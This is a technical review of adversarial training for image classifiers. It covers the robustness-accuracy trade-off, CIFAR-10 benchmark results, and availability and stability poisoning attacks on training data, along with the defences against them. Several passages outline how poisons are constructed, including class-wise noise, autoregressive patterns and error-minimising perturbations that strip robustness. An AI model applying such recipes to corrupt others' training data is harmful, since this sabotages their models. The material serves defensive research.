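2. The attacker shifts every feature by 0.02 against the label. The strong feature's average falls from 1 to 0.98, and each weak feature's average goes from 0.01 to $-0.01$. The score now averages $0.98-3=-2.02$ with the same spread, and the natural classifier is right about 0.1% of the time.
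3. The robust classifier's score averages 1 on unperturbed inputs and 0.98 under attack, with a standard deviation of $\tfrac13$. Its accuracy is 99.87% in the first case and 99.84% in the second.

Adversarial training on clean data finds the robust classifier because the inner attack subtracts the training budget from every feature's average. With a budget of $2\eta$, a weak feature's average has the wrong sign after the attack, so giving the feature any positive weight raises the adversarial risk. With a budget below $\eta$, the feature keeps a reduced weight. A poisoner can interfere with this by shifting the averages before training starts.

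With these numbers, robustness lowers natural accuracy by only 0.13 points, because the small $\sigma$ makes the strong feature nearly sufficient on its own. If $\sigma=1$ and everything else stays the same, the drop is 13.6 points, close to the twelve points that Tao and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | $\sigma$ | Unperturbed inputs | Inputs perturbed by $2\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
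| Natural | 1/3 | over 99.9999% | 0.12% |
| Robust | 1/3 | 99.87% | 99.84% |
| Natural | 1 | 97.7% | 15.6% |
| Robust | 1 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

### A limit that applies to every classifier

The model is adapted from one by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their version, the strong feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and matches the label with probability $p$. If $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. A classifier that averages enough weak features is over 99% accurate on unperturbed inputs, but under 1% accurate when the attacker can move each feature by $2\eta$.

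They also prove a limit for all classifiers, including nonlinear ones. If natural accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite class. If the attacker reverses the weak features of a class $+1$ input whose strong feature is correct, the result is indistinguishable from an unperturbed class $-1$ input whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier gives both inputs the same label, so it misclassifies one of them.

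With $p=0.95$, inputs with a misleading strong feature make up 5% of the unperturbed data. A classifier with 99% natural accuracy misclassifies at most a fifth of them, so it correctly classifies at most a fifth of the matching attacked inputs. These matching inputs make up 95% of the attacked data, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. Each point of natural accuracy above 95% lowers this cap by 19 points.

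The conflict between robustness and natural accuracy comes from the distribution itself, so more training data cannot remove it. The theorem doesn't show whether photographs resemble this distribution.

### Clean scores for each objective

RobustBench runs the same AutoAttack test on all its CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, or at 0.031 for a few older models. The entries below come from the papers that introduced the five objectives.

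| Objective | Network | Extra training data | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| FAT | WideResNet-34-10 | No | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| MART | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 87.50% | 56.29% |
| GAIRAT | WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 89.36% | 59.64% |

The entries share only their evaluation method. MART and GAIRAT were trained with additional images, so their higher scores are weak evidence about their loss functions. RobustBench also lists results by paper rather than by loss function, so the FAT entry may be the version built on TRADES.

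The nine-point lead of TRADES over PGD-AT on the same network comes partly from a difference in training recipe. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with a one-step method that takes little compute reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, and that a variant of PGD-AT did better. Tao and colleagues' plain PGD-AT run on the same kind of network scored at least 3.5 points lower.

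When PGD-AT and TRADES are trained with the same attack, their natural accuracies differ less than one might expect from their loss functions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) used the same ten-step attack for both on CIFAR-10 and reported natural accuracies of 83.71% for PGD-AT and 81.64% for TRADES. MART's leaderboard figure is a poor baseline because that model was trained with extra data, so a poisoning experiment needs its own MART run on clean data.

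PGD-AT on clean data also costs more on harder datasets. Tao and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached the following scores with a training budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95% | 50.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 56.15% | 24.30% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 49.34% | 18.54% |

### How the TRADES weight and the training budget move both scores

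Raising the TRADES weight $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 cost Zhang, Xing and colleagues nearly ten points of natural accuracy in exchange for greater robustness. The training budget has a larger effect. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and raised the training budget and the test limit together:

| Training budget and test limit | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
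|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.02% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 79.81% | 42.43% |
| 16/255 | 58.43% | 25.89% |

Natural accuracy falls by about three points when the perturbation budget rises from 2/255 to 4/255, and by 21 points when it rises from 8/255 to 16/255. In the Gaussian model, a larger budget cancels features that a smaller one leaves usable, which may explain this pattern. The fall in robust accuracy is harder to interpret because the test gets harder with each row. It does not mean that a network trained at 16/255 is less robust to a perturbation of 8/255.

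The one-step method is weaker than PGD-AT, so its exact figures don't apply to PGD-AT, but multi-step training has the same problem at large budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained a PreActResNet-18 with ten-step PGD and measured AutoAttack accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. A defender who enlarges the training budget to guard against poison loses accuracy even if the data turn out to be clean.

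High natural accuracy can also be a sign that adversarial training has failed. At 16/255, training with the simplest one-step attack gave the WideResNet 74.61% natural accuracy, 16 points above the method in the table, but no robust accuracy. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack. Researchers who report only natural accuracy after poisoning would miss this failure.

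### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

At the start of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had 93.68% natural and 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which trained a very large network, WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million samples. RobustBench lists the model as using 300 million synthetic images, made by a generative model, in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs.

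MeanSparse, a method that adds an extra operation to an already trained network, raised this model's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack adapted to that operation then cut the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified model's score. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks models by the strongest known attack for this reason. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still uses the uncorrected 75.28% and calls MeanSparse the most robust model.

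Bunzel focuses mainly on natural accuracy, comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench with standard models. On CIFAR-10, 41 robust models tested at a perturbation limit of 8/255 scored on average 7.92 points below the published standard score for exactly the same architecture. The average gap was 13.96 points for ten such models on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 points for 30 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection where the limit was 4/255.

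Those comparisons are rough because the standard scores come from papers with different training recipes. Bunzel's wider averages, which include approximate matches between architectures, are even less reliable. He reports a gap of 20.21 points for the leading CIFAR-100 model. This equals 95.34%, the figure he uses for the same network on CIFAR-10, minus the model's CIFAR-100 score.

Additional data has narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap considerably. The following RobustBench entries all use a WideResNet-70-16:

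| Additional training images | Year | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Both accuracies rose together. Bunzel's stand-in for a standard WideResNet-70-16 scores 95.34%, so the gap in natural accuracy was about ten points in 2020 and two in 2023. The training recipes also changed between the papers, so the data doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the last entry used half as many images as the one before it and gained 4.5 points on both measures, which suggests that image quality matters at least as much as quantity. The real photographs may not be necessary, since a model trained only on synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and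 Human-Alignment Studies* reached 93.27% natural and 71.7% robust accuracy.

Two entries have higher natural accuracy than RobustBench's standard model, which scores 94.78%. MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% natural and 69.71% robust accuracy, and a related method, adaptive smoothing, reaches 95.23% and 68.06%. Both run a ResNet-152 and a WideResNet-70-16 together, and in MixedNUTS one of them is a non-robust classifier. The standard model is a single WideResNet-28-10, so the comparison favors the two entries. Both have lower natural accuracy than the best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's data, which scores 99.50%.

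### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues think this loss of natural accuracy may be unavoidable. Besides proving the theorem, they trained networks on growing portions of several image datasets. With few training images, adversarial training improved natural accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. With more images, the robust networks were less accurate than the standard ones. This suggests that a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation, because more data should then have closed the gap.

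One objection is that the theorem builds in its conclusion, because it describes a distribution on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. People seem to be both when they classify photographs, since changing each pixel value by eight levels does not stop anyone from recognising a dog. Tsipras and colleagues reply that humans score below neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get much of their accuracy from such patterns, which robust training stops them from using.

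*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows that limited data alone can cause a trade-off in linear regression. It studies problems where one predictor has no error with or without perturbations, so the distribution itself doesn't force a trade-off. Training on perturbed examples can still raise the error on ordinary ones when samples are limited, even if every perturbed example has the correct label. A method that also uses unlabelled data avoids this harm. The paper doesn't establish the result for nonlinear models.

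The measurements on real images fit that explanation fairly well. When Tao and colleagues trained PGD-AT on a tenth of the clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached 63.90% natural accuracy and 30.65% under PGD-20, compared with 82.17% and 50.63% on the full set. On the leaderboard, the same pattern continues far beyond 50,000 images. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, which stopped at the full datasets. Up to that size, standard training probably gains more from each added image than adversarial training does. With more data, a robust network can still improve, but a standard network already near 95% has little left to gain.

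Others attribute the trade-off to the training objective. Bunzel cites *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which argues that the conflict comes from how researchers define robustness. Their leaderboard entries support this only modestly. With a million synthetic images and a WideResNet-28-10, their method beat a 2021 entry by 1.3 points in natural accuracy and 0.3 points in robust accuracy. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, it gained half a point in natural accuracy but lost almost a point in robust accuracy, which is an ordinary trade-off.

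Part of the limit on robust accuracy seems to be inherent in the 8/255 convention. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites scaling research that finds robust accuracy levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some attacked images also fool humans. If a perturbation makes an image look like another class, requiring the original label is a mistake in the test. The 90% ceiling is an extrapolation, and the best listed model, at 73.71%, is still well below it.

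On CIFAR-10, the data and training recipe explain much of the loss in clean accuracy that once seemed fundamental. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining gap of a few percentage points is inherent, because the published comparisons are between robust networks trained on tens of millions of synthetic images and standard networks trained without them. Training the standard networks on the same images might raise their accuracy too, which would widen the gap.

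## The case that adversarial training protects against poisoned images

Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy, but it may protect against more than test-time attacks. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) argue that it is also a principled defence against availability poisoning, and recommend it over standard training for anyone who collects data from untrusted sources. The same two lead authors introduced stability attacks a year later.

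Adversarial training is meant to make the poison harmless without discarding any images. Checking the labels instead would not help, because they are already correct. Filtering out the perturbed images wastes correctly labelled photographs, and it leaves no training set if the poisoner has altered every image.

### Proof that adversarial risk bounds the clean loss

Suppose a poisoner changes a clean image $x$ into $\hat{x}=x+p$, with $\|p\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, and leaves the label $y$ alone. The defender has only $\hat{x}$ and runs adversarial training on it with a training budget of the same size, $\epsilon$. The proof takes three steps:

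1. Distance is the same in both directions, so the clean image lies within $\epsilon$ of the poisoned one. The perturbation $\delta=-p$, which removes the poison exactly, is therefore among those the inner attack may choose.
2. The highest loss within the budget is at least as high as the loss at any one permitted point, so

$$L(\theta,x,y)=L(\theta,\hat{x}-p,y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\hat{x}+\delta,y).$$

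3. The inequality holds for every image, so it also holds for the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\hat{x}+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The left side is the natural risk (the average loss on the clean data), and the right side is the adversarial risk on the poisoned data.

For the proof to hold, the training budget must be large enough to cover the original pixel values. If the poisoner raises a pixel value from 120 to 128, a training budget of eight levels covers 120 to 136, including the original value. A budget of four levels covers only 124 to 132, so the first step of the proof fails.

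Tao and colleagues state the result, their Theorem 1, for whole distributions. They measure the gap between the clean distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the poisoned distribution $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$. This pairs clean inputs with poisoned ones so that the largest distance within any pair is as small as possible, and it forbids pairs with different labels. If $W_\infty(\mathcal{D},\hat{\mathcal{D}})\le\epsilon$, then

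$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(\theta,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\max_{W_\infty(\hat{\mathcal{D}},\mathcal{D}')\le\epsilon}\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(\theta,\mathcal{D}')\;=\;\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(\theta,\hat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The inequality holds because the clean distribution is one of the candidates for $\mathcal{D}'$. The equality is an existing result, which they cite.

The theorem's main strength is that it holds for any classifier, any measure of distance between inputs, and any method of choosing the perturbations. It therefore covers poisons nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the training budget and keep the correct labels.

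### What the bound leaves open

The bound may be too loose to be useful. If one counts mistakes instead of averaging the loss, the theorem guarantees that natural accuracy on clean data is at least as high as robust accuracy on the poisoned data. When robust accuracy is 50%, the theorem guarantees a natural accuracy of only 50%. Measured natural accuracies are much higher, so the theorem can explain only part of the defence's success.

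It also does not guarantee that training will reach a low adversarial risk, because a poison could make the adversarial loss harder to reduce. PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the loss it finds could be lower than the loss on the clean image. A low risk on the training images must also carry over to new images, which Tao and colleagues leave to future work.

The bound covers natural accuracy but not robust accuracy. If poisoning can shift an image by 8/255, an attacker who perturbs the clean test image by another 8/255 can move it 16/255 away from its poisoned version, twice the training budget of 8/255.

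The bound applies only if the training budget is at least as large as the poison budget, and any excess makes it looser.

### Five quick poisons and one slow one

Tao and colleagues tested the defence against six poisons, including five simple ones they designed, P1 to P5. P1 to P4 use a reference model given standard training on clean data. Two of these four are error-maximising perturbations that push each class towards a fixed wrong class, and the other two are error-minimising, or hypocritical, perturbations.

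| Poison | What it adds to each image | Same pattern for the whole class? | Time to make for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Features of a fixed wrong class | No | 38.5 minutes |
| P2 | Features of the correct class | No | 38.5 minutes |
| P3 | Features of a fixed wrong class | Yes | 30.5 minutes |
| P4 | Features of the correct class | Yes | 30.5 minutes |
| P5 | Random noise | Yes | 0.1 minutes |
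| L2C | Output of a trained auto-encoder | No | 7,411.9 minutes |

P1 closely resembles the class-targeted poison of Fowl and colleagues. P2 simplifies Huang and colleagues' method by using a finished reference model.

The sixth poison, L2C, comes from *Learning to Confuse* (2019). The method trains an auto-encoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a perturbation, against an imaginary victim classifier. It alternates between training the victim on poisoned images for a few steps and updating the auto-encoder to raise the victim's loss on clean images. This addresses the poisoner's nested optimisation problem more directly than the other five methods, but it took about five days of computation.

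### PGD-AT against the six poisons

In the main comparison, every poison could change each pixel value of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 8/255. Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the poisoned images and measured accuracy on clean test images. As a control, they trained networks on images with fresh random noise of up to 8/255 in place of the PGD perturbation.

| Training data | Standard training | Random-noise training | PGD-AT |
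|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| P1 | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| P2 | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| P3 | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| P4 | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| P5 | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

The poisons lowered standard training's score by 33 to 85 points. PGD-AT scored at most 2.34 points below its own score on clean data, and slightly above it on P2 and P3. FAT and GAIRAT also stayed close to their clean scores. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point between the PGD-AT scores mean little, but random variation can't explain a gap of 70 points.

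The pattern held in other settings. Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison for P1 to P5, this time limiting the perturbation by its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Adversarial training improved natural accuracy on all five network architectures they tried, although P5 had done little harm to one of them, DenseNet-121. Adversarial training also helped on a two-class set of larger photographs with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but the scores there are rough because the test set had only 100 images.

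They also poisoned the data for a task with no human labels, in which a network learns about images by predicting how far each has been rotated. The poisons damaged what the network learned, and adversarial training again repaired much of the damage.

### Both directions of poison in the Gaussian model

The Gaussian model of one strong and many weak features suggests why this works. In this example, $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma=1$, there are 30,000 weak features, and the poisoner and the defender each have a budget of $2\eta$. All averages below are in the direction of the correct label.

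An error-maximising poisoner lowers the average of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. Standard training then gives these features negative weights, and the classifier is right on only 15.9% of clean inputs. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, just as it does on clean data, because the inner attack can reverse the sign of an average of size $\eta$, whether it is positive or negative. The classifier is therefore right on 84.1% of clean inputs, the same as without the poison.

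An error-minimising poisoner raises the average of the weak features from $\eta$ to $3\eta$, so standard training relies too heavily on them. The inner attack in adversarial training subtracts $2\eta$, which brings the average back to $\eta$. Adversarial training then produces almost the same classifier as standard training on clean data, with 97.7% natural accuracy. This classifier still uses the weak features, so an attacker can exploit them at test time.

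Tao and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, adversarial training gives higher natural accuracy than standard training under either poison whenever $0<\eta<1/3$. In the error-minimising case, though, adversarial training has very little damage to repair. Standard training on that poison still reaches 97.1% in this example, and with $\sigma=1$ poisoning never lowers accuracy by more than about 3.5 points for any number of weak features. The linear model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but badly underestimates its size on CIFAR-10, where P2 lowered accuracy by 33 points and P4 by 81.

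### Poison as a shortcut

The optimal classifier in the Gaussian model uses all the evidence, including the strong feature, but a deep network often does not. After standard training on P5, the ResNet-18 scored about the same as random guessing, even though every training photograph still showed its subject clearly. The network had apparently learned the faint noise pattern of each class and little that would help it classify clean images.

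Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, explain this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an easily learned pattern that predicts the training labels but is absent from realistic test data. They trained a linear classifier to predict labels from the perturbations alone, using several published poisons. It fitted 91.5% of the perturbations for one poison and all of them for the rest. A linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images fitted only 49.9%.

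This could have been a side effect of how people make poisons, so the researchers also built one from scratch. For each class, they drew random points clustered around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, enlarged every coordinate into a patch of pixels, and added the faint result to the images. The patterns contained no features from any trained network and took less than three seconds to generate for CIFAR-10. Training on the poisoned images reduced a ResNet-18's natural accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. An easily separable pattern is enough to defeat standard training, provided it also survives the random cropping and flipping that usually accompany training, and the poison failed without the patches.

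Adversarial training removes the shortcut because the inner attack can cancel it. Suppose a poisoner adds one pattern to cat images and another to dog images, changing each pixel by at most eight levels. If the inner attack can also change each pixel by up to eight levels, it can subtract either pattern completely. A network that relies on the patterns will then have a high loss, which it can lower only by using something the attack cannot erase, such as the animal's shape.

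Random noise doesn't do this, as the control shows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. To detect a P5 pattern, a network can multiply each colour value by the corresponding value in the pattern and add up the products. Fresh random noise mostly cancels out in this sum, while the pattern contributes about 55 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the pattern remains easy to find unless the perturbation targets it.

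Adversarial training also cancels the shortcut only if the permitted perturbations include it. Tao and colleagues demonstrated this with images that stack a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. A network with standard training scored 99.9%, but only 49.1% after they randomised the digits. Adversarial training that could change any value by 0.3 scored little better, at 51.6%. The score rose to 91.2% when they let the attack change the digit completely but not the photograph, although they already knew where the shortcut was.

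### Autoregressive poisons and smaller training budgets

Linear separability is not the whole story. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, designed a poison that needs no reference model and targets the way convolutional networks process images:

1. Choose a set of eight weights for each class and colour channel.
2. Fill the first two rows and columns of a blank perturbation with random numbers.
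3. Slide a three-by-three window across the rest, and set each new value to the weighted sum of the other eight values in the window.
4. Cut off the random rows and columns, and scale the result to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.

The random start gives every image a different perturbation, but all the perturbations in a class follow the same rule. A small filter built from the rule's weights outputs exactly zero wherever the rule holds, so a convolutional network can recognise the class without using the subject of the photograph. Under standard training, the poison reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75%.

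A linear classifier cannot easily learn this rule. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023), it fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Linear separability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a poison to work. The perturbations can still act as a shortcut, since a three-layer convolutional network with hand-set weights can classify them perfectly.

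Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, raise another difficulty for the linear-shortcut explanation. Linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images still reached over 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks fell to around 10%. If the poison were only a linear shortcut, one might expect the linear classifiers to suffer most. They suggest that effective poisons reduce the statistical dependence between a network's internal features for clean and poisoned images. Across the poisons they compared, larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (rank correlation 0.78), which gives their explanation some support but doesn't establish the cause. The proof of Theorem 1 does not depend on either explanation.

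The autoregressive poison is a useful independent test, because a different group designed it after the defence was public. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the poison budget at an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 and varied the training budget. The table gives natural accuracy after adversarial training:

| Training budget ($\ell_2$) | Clean data | Autoregressive | Error-maximising | Error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
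| 0.125 | 87.07% | 33.22% | 33.30% | 70.66% |
| 0.25 | 84.75% | 57.08% | 72.27% | 84.80% |
| 0.5 | 81.19% | 81.27% | 81.15% | 83.04% |
| 0.75 | 77.01% | 79.07% | 78.73% | 79.11% |

At a training budget of 0.5, all three poisons had lost their effect, within error bars of about three points. This is better than the theorem guarantees, because its bound only covers budgets of at least 1.

Tao and colleagues found something similar with a poison budget of 0.5. The best training budget was about 0.4 for P3 and P4 and 0.25 for P1 and P2, and a budget of about 0.1 removed most of the damage from P5. Larger budgets slightly reduced natural accuracy, and smaller ones left some of the poison's effect. The defender probably only needs to weaken a shortcut until the content of the image predicts the label better than the shortcut does.

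A defender who doesn't know which poison is present can't safely rely on this margin. At a training budget of 0.25, adversarial training fully restored accuracy on the error-minimising poison, but accuracy on the autoregressive poison remained almost 28 points below the clean score. The cautious choice is to match the training budget to the largest plausible poison budget, which is also the only choice the theorem supports.

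### The cost when there is no poison

The main practical objection is that most datasets may not be poisoned, so a defender who uses PGD-AT as a precaution would often lose more than nine points of natural accuracy for nothing. Reducing the training budget helps only a little. In the autoregressive experiments, even the smallest budget lowered accuracy on clean data by 6.5 points, and it barely protected against two of the three poisons. The PGD steps also make training take several times more computation.

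The value of adversarial training as a precaution depends on how likely poisoning is. For five of the six poisons at 8/255, PGD-AT gives higher expected accuracy than standard training once the probability of poisoning exceeds about 11 or 12%. For P2, the mildest, the threshold is 27%. Few people who train classifiers on scraped photographs would think it that likely that someone has altered every image. But the calculation treats all lost accuracy as equally bad, and a classifier that fails almost completely may do far more harm than one that is nine points less accurate.

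A defender with some trusted test images can do better by trying standard training first. If natural accuracy is normal, the defender keeps the full 94.62%. If it collapses, the defender can run adversarial training on the same poisoned images and recover most of the lost accuracy. This approach adds one standard training run. It is less reliable against mild poisons, because 61% accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset might only mean that the task is hard.

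The evidence therefore supports adversarial training more strongly as a remedy for poisoned data than as the general replacement for standard training that Tao and colleagues recommend. Another drawback, which they acknowledge, is that it can widen differences in accuracy between groups.

Some poisons can be countered with a fraction of the computation that adversarial training takes. The 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trains a linear classifier on the poisoned images, treats the directions it has learned as the shortcut, and subtracts them from every image before standard training. This was often more effective than adversarial training against linearly separable patterns shared by a whole class. But it depends on a linear classifier finding the pattern, which autoregressive poisons make difficult. The bound for adversarial training covers any pattern within the budget.

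## The case that poisoning removes the robustness

The experiments that support adversarial training as a defence against poisoning measured natural accuracy. Most people who use adversarial training want robust accuracy, and a network can lose much of that while keeping its natural accuracy. Tao and colleagues raised this problem in their NeurIPS 2022 paper on stability attacks. They tested four availability poisons from earlier papers, which had not measured robust accuracy after poisoning, and a fifth that they designed to lower robust accuracy.

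Their result doesn't contradict the proof in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, which bounds only the loss on unperturbed test images.

### How an error-minimising shift cancels the training budget

In the Gaussian model, adversarial training on clean data ignores the weak features because the inner attack reverses their averages. A poisoner can prevent this by strengthening those features in advance. Suppose the reference model is the natural classifier, which gives every feature a positive weight. The error-minimising perturbation then moves each feature by the full poison budget $\epsilon$ towards the correct label, and the victim trains on

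$$x_1\sim\mathcal{N}\big((1+\epsilon)y,\sigma^2\big),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big((\eta+\epsilon)y,\sigma^2\big).$$

The classes are now easier to separate than before. Tao and colleagues prove, as Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper, that the best linear classifier under adversarial training with budget $\epsilon$ on this data is the natural classifier. The argument takes three steps:

1. The inner attack shifts every feature by $\epsilon$ against the classifier. A weak feature still has an average of $\eta$ in the direction of the label afterwards, so the best classifier gives it a positive weight.
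2. With positive weights $w_i$, the average score after the attack is

$$w_1(1+\epsilon-\epsilon)+\sum_{i\ge 2}w_i(\eta+\epsilon-\epsilon)=w_1+\eta\sum_{i\ge 2}w_i.$$

3. This is also the average score on clean data with no attack, and the spread is the same. Minimising the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is therefore the same problem as minimising ordinary mistakes on the clean data, and the natural classifier solves it.

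With $\eta=0.01$, $\epsilon=0.02$, $\sigma=1$ and 30,000 weak features, the victim model has 97.7% natural accuracy and 15.6% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on clean data would have given 84.1% natural accuracy and 83.6% robust accuracy.

A defender who validates on held-out poisoned data will not notice the problem. If the defender perturbs those examples by 0.02, the natural classifier still gets 97.7% of them right and the robust classifier only 84.1%, so the natural classifier looks better even though it is fragile. To find the damage, the defender has to attack clean examples at test time.

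When an error-maximising shift moves the features the other way, adversarial training still gives the weak features no weight and produces the robust classifier. Theorem 1 of the 2022 paper proves this for $\eta/2 \le \epsilon < 1/2$.

### Why a budget of ε + η is enough here and 2ε is enough in general

A larger training budget can undo the shift. The poisoned weak features have an average of $\eta+\epsilon$, so an inner attack of exactly that size reduces their average to zero. They then contain only noise, and the best linear classifier drops them. After the same attack, the strong feature still has an average of $1-\eta$. By Theorem 3, a budget of $\epsilon+\eta$ yields the robust classifier, and any smaller budget leaves some weight on every weak feature.

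Some weight can be very little weight, however. The best linear classifier's weights are proportional to the averages that remain after the inner attack, which gives the following accuracies on clean inputs for the same example:

| Training budget | Weak feature's remaining average | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 97.7% | 15.6% |
| 0.025 | 0.005 | 97.1% | 34.5% |
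| 0.028 | 0.002 | 93.5% | 63.8% |
| 0.030 | 0 | 84.1% | 83.6% |

The theorem's threshold is necessary for obtaining exactly the robust classifier, but a budget of 0.028, slightly below the threshold, restores about 70% of the lost robust accuracy.

On real images nobody knows $\eta$, and there is no single value of it. Theorem 4 gives a budget that works for any data distribution and any poison of size $\epsilon$. Let $p$ be the poison in an image and $\delta'$ a perturbation that a test-time attacker might add to the clean version, with both at most $\epsilon$. To get from the poisoned image to the attacked one, the inner attack must remove the poison and add the attacker's perturbation. By the triangle inequality, this combined change is no larger than the sum of its parts:

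$$\|\delta'-p\|\;\le\;\|\delta'\|+\|p\|\;\le\;2\epsilon.$$

An inner attack with budget $2\epsilon$ therefore covers everything the test-time attacker can do, and

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le 2\epsilon}L(\theta,x+p+\delta,y)\;\ge\;\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta',y).$$

If the poison raises a pixel value from 120 to 128 and a test-time attacker lowers the clean value from 120 to 112, the two altered values differ by 16 levels. A training budget of eight levels is too small to cover that difference, so the budget would have to be at least 16.

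The same reasoning applies when the budgets differ. If the training budget exceeds the poison budget by some amount, the adversarial risk during training bounds the risk from test-time perturbations of that amount. When the two budgets are equal, the excess is zero, and only the guarantee for natural accuracy from *Better Safe Than Sorry* remains. Researchers had set the training, poison and test-time budgets all to 8/255, where the theory gives no guarantee of robustness.

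Theorem 4 is also weaker than Tao and colleagues suggest when they describe a budget of $2\epsilon$ as sufficient to ensure robustness. It guarantees only that a network's accuracy on clean training images perturbed by $\epsilon$ is at least its accuracy on poisoned training images perturbed by $2\epsilon$, which may be low. Even with clean training data, a PreActResNet-18 trained with ten-step PGD scored only 22.29% under AutoAttack at 16/255. Accuracy may be higher on poisoned images, which can be easier to fit, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

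### PGD-AT on five poisoned versions of CIFAR-10

The poison, the adversarial training and the test-time attacks all used a budget of 8/255. To make their own poison, Tao and colleagues first adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for ten epochs with a smaller budget of 2/255. They then froze this reference model and ran 100 steps of PGD on each training image to lower the model's loss on the correct label. They trained the victim, another ResNet-18, on the poisoned images with PGD-AT for 100 epochs.

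One of the four earlier poisons, NTGA, is new here. It uses a neural tangent kernel, a mathematical stand-in for a very wide network, as its reference model. The scores are averages over three runs, measured on clean test images:

| Poison | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17% | 50.63% | 46.99% |
| L2C | 81.25% | 48.25% | 44.79% |
| Huang and colleagues (error-minimising) | 83.67% | 50.74% | 47.25% |
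| NTGA | 82.99% | 49.17% | 45.36% |
| Fowl and colleagues (error-maximising) | 77.35% | 49.95% | 46.13% |
| Stability poison (error-minimising) | 88.07% | 37.61% | 35.44% |

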